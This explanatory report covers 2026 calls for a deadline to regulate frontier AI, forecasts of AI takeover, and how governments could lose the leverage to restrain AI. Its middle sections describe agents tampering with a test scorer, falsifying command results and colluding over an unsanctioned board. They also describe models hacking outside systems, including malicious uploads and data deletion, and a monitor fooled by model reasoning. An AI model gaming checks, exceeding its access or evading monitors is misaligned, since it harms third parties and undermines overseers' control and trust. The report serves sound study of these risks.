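# Calls for a Fixed Deadline to Regulate Advanced AI: The Case, the Objections and What a Slowdown Would Require

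## What a regulatory deadline for AI is, and why the calls grew in 2026

A regulatory deadline for AI is a date by which governments should have legal limits on the most advanced AI systems agreed or in force. The scientists, officials and campaigners who ask for one think limits may work only if they come within a year or a few years. Others expect slower change, or doubt that a rushed law would help.

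The clearest recent example came from António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations. At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, he asked the UN's member states "to develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). That would put the deadline in November 2027. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint of the UN's own news report, says the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, with support for countries that need help applying them. Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another, according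 to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

None of this would bind anyone as it stands. A Secretary-General cannot legislate, and the framework he described is "principles-based". The one-year date is also softer than the headlines suggest, because in the version that allAfrica carried he asked governments only to "begin discussions". The next day he told the UN Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) shows that he used the phrase "legally binding" there only for a proposed instrument on autonomous weapons. The UN's existing forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva in July, and GDN Online reported that the meeting was not meant to produce a treaty. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so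 a successor will be in charge for nearly eleven of the twelve months.

The call still marks a change in how governments talk about AI. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) cites a UN count of 135 leaders who raised concerns about the technology at the General Assembly's high-level week in September, up from three in 2017. Guterres added a deadline measured in months.

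### What the limits would cover

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with companies' work on their successors. A law on frontier AI written in 2026 would therefore cover different systems by 2028 unless it defined the term by a fixed measure. A binding limit is a legally enforceable restriction on AI development. The code of conduct that American technology executives accepted from President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary, so it is not a binding limit.

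Supporters of a deadline worry most about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. The extreme case is AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals hold decisive power and people cannot stop them. Many of the demands single out superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost every task. (The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general.) One possible route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and those systems then do more of the research. If that loop ran fast, AI could advance from this year's frontier models to superintelligence in less time than a legislature needs to pass a bill.

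### Rules by a date, a stop, and a slowdown

Campaigners and officials make at least three demands that listeners easily take for one another.

A deadline for having rules places an obligation on governments. Guterres's year is such a deadline, as is the one in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal for an international agreement by the end of 2026. Companies could go on developing at full speed until the rules took effect, and afterwards too if the rules required only testing and reporting. Guterres said in Bridgetown that his purpose was not "to stop innovation or spread fear".

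A date for stopping development requires companies to cease work on some class of systems from a given day. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records one demand to stop work on frontier AI as a whole. The declaration in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* is narrower. Its signatories want governments to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". Such a ban ends when its conditions are met rather than on a set date, and people could argue for years over whether they have been met.

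Some calls for a slowdown set no date. A slowdown is a deliberate cut in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and a pause is a slowdown in which that rate falls to zero for a time. *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a Team Human petition led by popular video creators, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements" but doesn't specify a date or a speed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also called for a slowdown in September, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta want to go ahead at full speed, The Express Tribune reported.

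Speakers, including Guterres, switch between these demands. He also said in Bridgetown that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, that would limit how fast AI can develop, which is stricter than anything in the framework he wanted within the year. The difference matters because the demands need different evidence. Someone can accept that governments should have testing rules by late 2027 without accepting a moratorium, and the case for those rules would be unaffected even if nobody could enforce a moratorium.

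### The break-ins of 2026

Demands like these predate the summer of 2026. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) dates from March, and its backers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, as well as campaign groups such as Pause AI. By the summer, supporters could also point to real incidents in which AI agents, models that work through a task by themselves over many steps, had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations during tests.

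The largest case involved OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July it was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to break a target program and retrieve a secret string as proof. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files over a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and helped one another cheat. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. These figures come from the report that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

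METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of what the agents were doing. Its three authors, Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and took no payment from the company.

Their conclusion about motive differs from the first reports. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in July that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. But the agents hardly needed solutions. Greenblatt writes in a summary of the findings that within about four hours of activity they had worked out a general method for producing the flags. However, they had mistakenly inferred that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had clearly cheated. So the reason they most often gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, so that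 they could trick it or tamper with it. Some looked for answers to particular tasks, or for login credentials and computing infrastructure that the group could share.

The agents did all this to pass a test. The investigators searched for attempts to deceive people and found few. A typical example of the worst was a harmful code submission with a misleading description. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' intent, but less so about their behaviour. More than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately falsified command results, though the ones the investigators saw were crude trials and easy to notice. Some agents also ended their own runs early so that the others could learn how the scoring worked. Their behaviour shows that a goal as dull as a test score is enough to produce coordinated rule-breaking on a large scale, though it doesn't show that the agents wanted power.

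The investigation was also narrow, and dealt almost entirely with 7 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's later account, agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the compromise of the company's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The agreed scope did not include OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs. The report therefore does not establish whether the rest of the episode was harmless or worse than the part it covered.

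Nine days after OpenAI made its incident public, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 30 July 2026). It found a fourth case in August, and in September it published a longer assessment of what had gone wrong in the models' behaviour.

The setting was much the same in all four. An outside partner had built hacking exercises, and the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products, which is normal for such tests. What followed varied a good deal:

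- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other parties' accounts and stopped when it recognised that they were real. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it carried on attacking in most of the runs, so the good ending may have been luck.
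- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures because the models had regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. By September, it had withdrawn that interpretation. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model's actions hardly changed. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now faults the models for biased reasoning, meaning they interpret evidence in whatever way lets them continue, and for recklessness, meaning they are willing to do harm to finish the task. In a replica of one such exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about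 what the lower figure means because the replica really is a simulation.

Anthropic also reported that it found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide evidence. This is a company's judgement of its own product, and the company adds that the incidents are a reason to pace frontier development, a policy it already supports. It has given METR access to the transcripts for an independent investigation. The four cases do not include one that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on 4 August from its own work with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in that case had deliberately given the model internet access.

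The agents at both companies slipped their limits for hours or days, but people could still end the tests and study the records, so neither case was a loss of control in the sense defined above. Every agent had been set to hack something, which makes the incidents weak evidence about ordinary use. They also provide no basis for choosing a deadline, because they do not indicate how soon there might be systems that people cannot stop. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. If so, a rule requiring isolated tests would have prevented them, and such a rule need not slow anyone's research.

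Regulators should worry more about how late the developers found out. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August because its first search, through roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. A second search, through 481 million, found the same four cases and nothing else as severe. The company's checks before release had given no warning. One of its newer monitoring tools, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Some proposals would replace the calendar date with a trigger, a measured event or capability that brings a limit into effect. A trigger works only if somebody notices the event in time, and nobody noticed the Opus 4.6 incident when it happened.

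### From warning shot to prohibition

By late September, AI had become a major topic at the General Assembly. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) attributed this to the incidents and to warnings from people inside the companies. One of the three Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

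Andrea Miotti (2026) used the same phrase in one of the bluntest versions of the demand, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, an opinion article in TIME magazine. Miotti argued that governments should not wait for "another warning shot" and "need to act now to prohibit superintelligence". Miotti founded ControlAI, which campaigns for the same ban. ControlAI argues in *Superintelligent AI* that leading experts rank the risk of human extinction from AI with that of nuclear war, and that prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI can prevent such an extinction.

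The demand is for an immediate stop to one kind of AI system, not to the whole industry, so current products could stay on sale. The phrase "while we still can" implies that governments can impose limits that work today but will later lose that power. People in the debate call the period before that loss "the window".

The summer's events support this conclusion less directly than the phrase "warning shot" suggests. None of the models in the break-ins was superintelligent, so a ban on superintelligence would not by itself have stopped the tests in which they misbehaved. The incidents support Miotti's position only by extrapolation. If present models disregard limits to pass an exercise, much more capable ones might do so where nobody could switch them off. That worry is reasonable, but it depends on whether the faults that Anthropic and METR describe will grow or shrink as models improve.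 The fall from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's replica is at least a hint that training can reduce them.

### The argument in four premises

Miotti's article and Guterres's speech ask for very different things, yet both draw on a common argument. Put as premises that one can test separately, it runs:

1. People could lose control of frontier AI soon, within a few years.
2. Governments' means of restraining the companies and their systems are shrinking.
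3. Binding rules take a long time to make.
4. Binding limits would lower the risk.

The conclusion is that governments must start now and finish by a date not far off.

The possibility of an early loss of control has some official backing. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* quotes a June 2026 warning from the UN's scientific panel on AI that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". Such a warning becomes an argument for a deadline only when someone gives it a timeframe, as the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton have done.

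Guterres has been more explicit than most about governments' shrinking means to regulate AI. "The door is still open. It will not stay open long," he said in Geneva in July, according to L'Orient Today. In Bridgetown he described power moving from states to a small number of companies and people. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed there that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said that this had to be a condition of the sale. Barbados would then have by contract a power that a larger state might impose by law. But the jump from three worried leaders to 135 looks like a growing will to act, and after a public scandal governments can win powers that they could not have won a year earlier. It is not yet clear whether governments' will to act is growing faster than their leverage is falling.

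A forecast of when AI could become dangerous implies a deadline for regulation because rules take time to make. Suppose people could lose control of advanced AI in three years, and a law needs two years from the decision to regulate until it binds companies in practice, a span known as the lead time. Governments would then have one year to decide. If lead times were short, or if emergency powers could replace ordinary legislation, the same forecast would justify far less hurry.

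The premise that supporters of a deadline most often take for granted is that limits would help. Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because authorities held the makers to account. The comparison is fair up to a point, but regulators in those fields could mostly learn from accidents that were terrible but survivable, and supporters of a deadline fear one that is not. Limits could also raise the risk if they held back careful developers and left the others free. In a message to the Bridgetown summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government have signed, before they get access to markets. Such a condition could work without a world treaty, but only on companies that want to sell in those markets.

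Either loss of control or loss of government leverage would be enough to close the window for regulation, provided that the danger is real at some point. The case for a fixed date also depends on rules being slow to put in place. Otherwise there would be a reason to act eventually, but not by a particular date. The claim that limits help needs stronger support as the proposed limits get stricter. Guterres's framework requires only that common testing and reporting do some good. A prohibition has to do enough good to justify giving up whatever benefits superintelligence might have brought, and it has to hold in every country able to build it.

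## Estimates of how soon AI could escape human control

The case for a deadline begins with the claim that people could lose control of frontier AI within a few years. In November 2026, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated how likely this is. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and made modern chatbots possible. He later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and now runs the Alignment Research Center. He has just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but gave his estimates as a private citizen, as Constantin notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026).

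### Christiano's figures and what each one assumes

Some of the figures come from the Hinton Lectures, three evenings in Toronto that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton organised. Christiano said there that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By his definition, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), a takeover means that AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hopes the real chance is lower because he hopes governments will slow development.

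A takeover in this sense would not necessarily kill anyone, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during it or soon after. He also told the audience that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most of them, but the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below half.

The other figures come from *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview published on 16 November. Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put the risk significantly above 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them much. He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year, again if nobody slows down.

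| Event | Period from November 2026 | Assumed pace of development | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | One year | Whatever he expects to happen, including some slowing | About 10% |
| AI takeover | One year | Full speed, few precautions | Significantly more than 10% |
| Superintelligence | One year | Current trajectory, no slowing | About one in three |
| AI takeover | Three years | As fast as possible | About 50% |

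The estimates of 10% within one year and 50% within three years rest on different assumptions, so combining them gives a misleading picture of how the risk changes from year to year. The 10% includes futures in which companies or governments slow down, and the 50% excludes them. Taken together, they imply that the chance of takeover rises from 10% in the first year to about 25% in each of the next two. If the full-speed figure for the first year were 20%, which would fit "significantly more", the chance in each later year would be about 21%, almost the same as in the first.

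The relation between the two one-year figures is:

risk over the year = (chance of full speed × risk at full speed) + (chance of slowing × risk with slowing)

If the overall risk is 10% and the risk at full speed is 20%, the chance that development goes ahead at full speed is at most one half. The 20% is only an illustration, but any figure well above 10% would also imply a substantial chance that development does not go at full speed. Christiano's 10% therefore depends partly on how he expects companies and governments to behave, and it could rise without any news about AI if he came to expect less of them. A government that did nothing because of the 10% estimate would remove part of the response that the estimate assumes, which would push the risk above 10%.

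The two estimates also don't imply that superintelligence, once built, would take over 30% of the time (10% divided by one-third). Only the one-in-three estimate assumes no slowdown. Also, a superintelligence that arrived in the eleventh month would have only a few weeks to take over within the year that the 10% covers.

None of these figures is precise. "More like 10% than 1%" gives only an order of magnitude. In the first lecture, Christiano said there was meaningful risk within six to 12 months. Scott (2026) reports in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* that he said "six to 18 months" the next evening. A careful speaker could give both ranges, but legislators shouldn't base a deadline on the difference between them.

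### The 18 months that Hinton took to Dublin

That week Hinton presented one of Christiano's timeframes to the leaders of the European Union, who met in Dublin on 13 November. Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026) describes the meeting as their first dedicated strategic discussion of AI. Much of the programme was about competitiveness. The two people who briefed the leaders were Hinton and Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, according to Stanciuc's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (2026). Hinton warned that humanity could be "toast" if it cannot control AI, according to Burne's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (2026).

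The 18-month figure that Hinton brought with him came from Christiano, who took seriously the possibility that AI smarter than people would arrive within that time, though he did not think this the most likely timing. Counted from the summit, the 18 months end in May 2028. If a parliament took that long to pass a law, the systems it wanted to limit might already be running, so limits meant to precede those systems would have to bind companies earlier.

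Hinton earlier estimated about ten years. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports that he now concedes superintelligence is closer than he ever believed. His change of mind is informative, since he spent his career on neural networks. But when he repeats Christiano's number, leaders should still count it as one forecast.

In his own argument, Hinton addresses whether people could keep control of AI but says little about when they might lose it. He compares a person supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult, and he points out that nature offers few examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. The comparison is vivid, but developers can design, inspect and retrain a model, at least for now, which a child cannot do with an adult. How long that advantage lasts depends on how fast the models change.

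### AI takes over more of AI research

Christiano expects trouble soon because of recursive self-improvement. He argues that progress speeds up as AI does more of the research, and that people then understand less and less of what the systems are doing until they can no longer correct them.

Christiano was particularly struck by a surge of mathematical results that AI systems produced in October 2026, which he argued in Toronto surpassed the previous decade. He called it "an extremely alarming warning shot" and asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning. He granted that machine learning is messier and more constrained by computing power. Researchers have to test a new training method by running it on expensive chips and waiting, which mathematicians don't need to do to check a proof. But AI companies are putting far more money and attention into automating their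 own research than into mathematics.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic tries to measure how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The main result, published in September 2026, is that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

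IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but none was fully autonomous.

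The records are real and the rise is steep, but the ratings are judgements that one version of Claude made about another. The share of work Claude does also doesn't measure how much faster research gets. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would take 74% as long, making it only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from the much larger share that people and Claude do together, and the index does not measure how much time that saves.

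METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, examined the same question inside Anthropic. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

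### How much faster progress has become

The best outside estimate of the speed-up in AI development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

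The calculation behind it uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the company's score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

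METR then guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Taken literally, this means progress would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, instead of twice the old rate. The guess matters more to Christiano's argument than the doubling does, because a speed-up caused by AI could lead to further speed-ups, while one that came from people having a good year can fade.

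The public cannot check METR's judgement on the central point, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR, however, took no payment and had the right to disclose that the redactions mattered.

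*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running thread, offers a less alarming explanation in a comment on METR's report. It observes that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer and owe much of their skill to heavy reinforcement learning. Nobody attributed that doubling to AI agents doing research, because agents were not good enough then. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up in 2024 and doubled their pace only in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later.

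This fits the public data well. METR says that causes other than AI probably influenced the late-2025 acceleration, and it has ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, and it also ties this to the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not concentrated their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of task. Progress may have sped up most on the tasks companies train for, in which case a benchmark average overstates the gain in general ability.

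The break is much sharper in OpenAI's data. Before teaching a model to be useful, a company pretrains it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model does this on text it has not seen. If the model gave probability p to the piece that came next, its penalty is −log p, and the loss is the average penalty. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing among.

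In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published this score for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, as part of a proposal for shared safety limits. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Measured as perplexity, the improvement rose from about 2% a year to about 14%.

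The steep stretch covers less than a year, and OpenAI admits that it had little test text, which came from its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, though he mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison. He also notes that the loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

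That flat stretch suggests another explanation for the kink. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026 and then applied the backlog of ordinary human research all at once. The kink would then reflect OpenAI catching up. gw writes that METR should have treated this as the default explanation but left it out. I would expect a catch-up to end once OpenAI had used up the backlog, whereas self-accelerating research should keep the line steep. Another year of data would help distinguish the two explanations.

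Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and stressed that the score does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, shows how much this omission can matter by comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively.

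In 2026, OpenAI's loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, broke sharply from its trend, while two broad capability indices stayed on theirs. METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a model may improve more at predicting text than at long tasks. METR calls this a hypothesis. Until someone tests it, the "seven times faster" figure applies only to one score at one company. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October.

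### Oversight falls behind

Faster AI progress is more dangerous if people's ability to monitor the systems doesn't keep pace. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, has found that this ability is declining. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by AISI on 2 December, explains that developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. An agent is monitorable to the extent that the monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. Several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

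This finding comes from tests by a government body with early access to the models, so it is better evidence than a company's account of itself. It concerns the chance of catching misbehaviour, and it does not show that models misbehave more often or establish a point at which monitoring stops working.

Anthropic's September figures show how much the company already depends on automated monitors. In August its agents made more than a billion decisions, and a system that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 reach a human reviewer. Most of the rest may well be harmless, but people have to trust the system's ranking to conclude that. Christiano expects this dependence to grow because he thinks large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow.

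Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the skills that matter for AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. One reason is that the best models now score near the top of many tests, so those tests can't distinguish a good model from a much better one. Evaluators could therefore lose track of how fast these skills are improving when it matters most.

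### From measurements to probabilities

Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence is his own judgement, and it can't be calculated from these measurements. He says METR's finding about Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results changed his mind, but he also has to estimate at least three things that nobody has measured.

He has to judge whether the acceleration will compound. If the pace of progress doubles once and stays there, three years of work takes 18 months. If it doubles again after every year's worth of progress, the first year's worth takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks, so the same work takes less than 11 months, and each further year's worth takes half as long as the one before. A shortage of chips or good ideas could stop this early. The data so far cover only one doubling, at Anthropic, which is too little to tell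 whether it was a one-off gain or the first of a series.

He also has to judge how far away superintelligence is. No one knows what loss or benchmark score corresponds to AI that is much better than humans at almost everything, so even a perfect forecast of either would not give a date for its arrival.

The step from superintelligence to takeover depends on what the systems would try to do and whether people could stop them. Christiano thinks it quite likely that developers would at some point be unable to control what they were producing during rapid self-improvement. He thinks the odds that any single current approach to the problem would work are no better than even. The 2026 break-ins support his view to the extent that they show models ignoring limits, but investigators found no attempt by the models to gain power. This step has less data behind it than any other part of the estimate,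 and reasonable people who accept every measurement can still put the risk far below 10%, or above it.

### Other forecasts

Pachocki expects something close to what Christiano fears in machine learning. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Pachocki sees unpublished results that outside forecasters do not, which is a reason to take him seriously, but his company also gains when investors believe such breakthroughs are near. His forecast is about better training methods, which could arrive in 2027 without superintelligence following that year.

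Christiano told the Toronto audience that the current pace of AI progress cannot last indefinitely, but that there was no evidence of a slowdown within four years and that another ten years of progress was reasonably likely. So even if his one-year figures are too high and the danger does not arrive in 2027, it could still arrive in 2031.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has by contrast moved its dates later. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had, mainly because the group expected less of a speed-up from AI before that point. The acceleration that METR measured in 2026 bears on that assumption, so the longer timeline may already be out of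 date.

Surveys of researchers have given later dates still. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked 2,778 of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The forecast for the full automation of every occupation didn't reach 50% until 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. The researchers answered in late 2023, before the first reasoning models came out.

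## How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

A government could lose the power to restrain AI while every AI system still obeyed its operators. If anyone could download a dangerous model, or train one on a few hidden chips, a law against building it would come too late. This could happen before the takeover that Christiano fears becomes possible.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the fullest account of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have drafted an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development. MIRI presented the paper at a workshop of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The paper contains reasoning rather than experiments, and is most useful as a list of things for governments to watch.

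### One plan and fifteen ways to break it

Barnett examines what would make each part of a plan for restraining AI fail. The plan comes from a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), a MIRI team that included Barnett. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. To enforce the ban, members would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

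Barnett identifies fifteen developments that could make this plan fail. He rates them only by whether governments could undo them, and doesn't estimate how likely they are. The table shows his ratings and the evidence that each development is under way.

| Development | Can governments reverse it? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips spread too widely to track | With difficulty | Smuggling, and legal sales to more countries |
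| Many more factories make AI chips | With difficulty | Little; a few factories make nearly all advanced chips |
| Cheats defeat the monitoring of chips | Yes | None, because no monitoring regime exists |
| Developers train across many small clusters | With difficulty | Working examples, and steady published research |
| Algorithmic progress continues | Almost impossible | Strong |
| New methods, or longer running times, replace training compute | Almost impossible | Reasoning models already gain from running longer |
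| Limits on AI research fail | With difficulty | No such limits exist, but AI is doing more of the research |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | Disputed |
| Someone releases or leaks one | Almost impossible | Public models are getting better at hacking |
| Someone releases one that can survive without people | Almost impossible | No clear case |
| Society depends on AI or wants more of it | With difficulty | Large investments that assume further progress |
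| AI companies gain political influence | Yes | Heavy lobbying, though some companies want a slowdown |
| States refuse inspections | Yes | Untested |
| States won't punish violations | Yes | Untested |
| Power spreads beyond the US and China, or the two fight | With difficulty | The two still dominate AI |

The five developments that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy easily. Three of the four reversible ones are political. This difference helps in judging whether governments' will to act is growing faster than their leverage is falling. With more political will, governments can reverse a refusal to allow inspections or strengthen a law that lobbyists have weakened, but they cannot undo the discovery of a cheaper way to train a model.

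Which developments matter also depends on the plan. A framework like the one Guterres proposed, with common testing and incident reports, would still work after most of these developments because it doesn't rely on finding every chip. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring may matter little to rules based on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports. His window is the period in which governments can still impose and verify a strict limit, and they could adopt weaker rules long after it closed.

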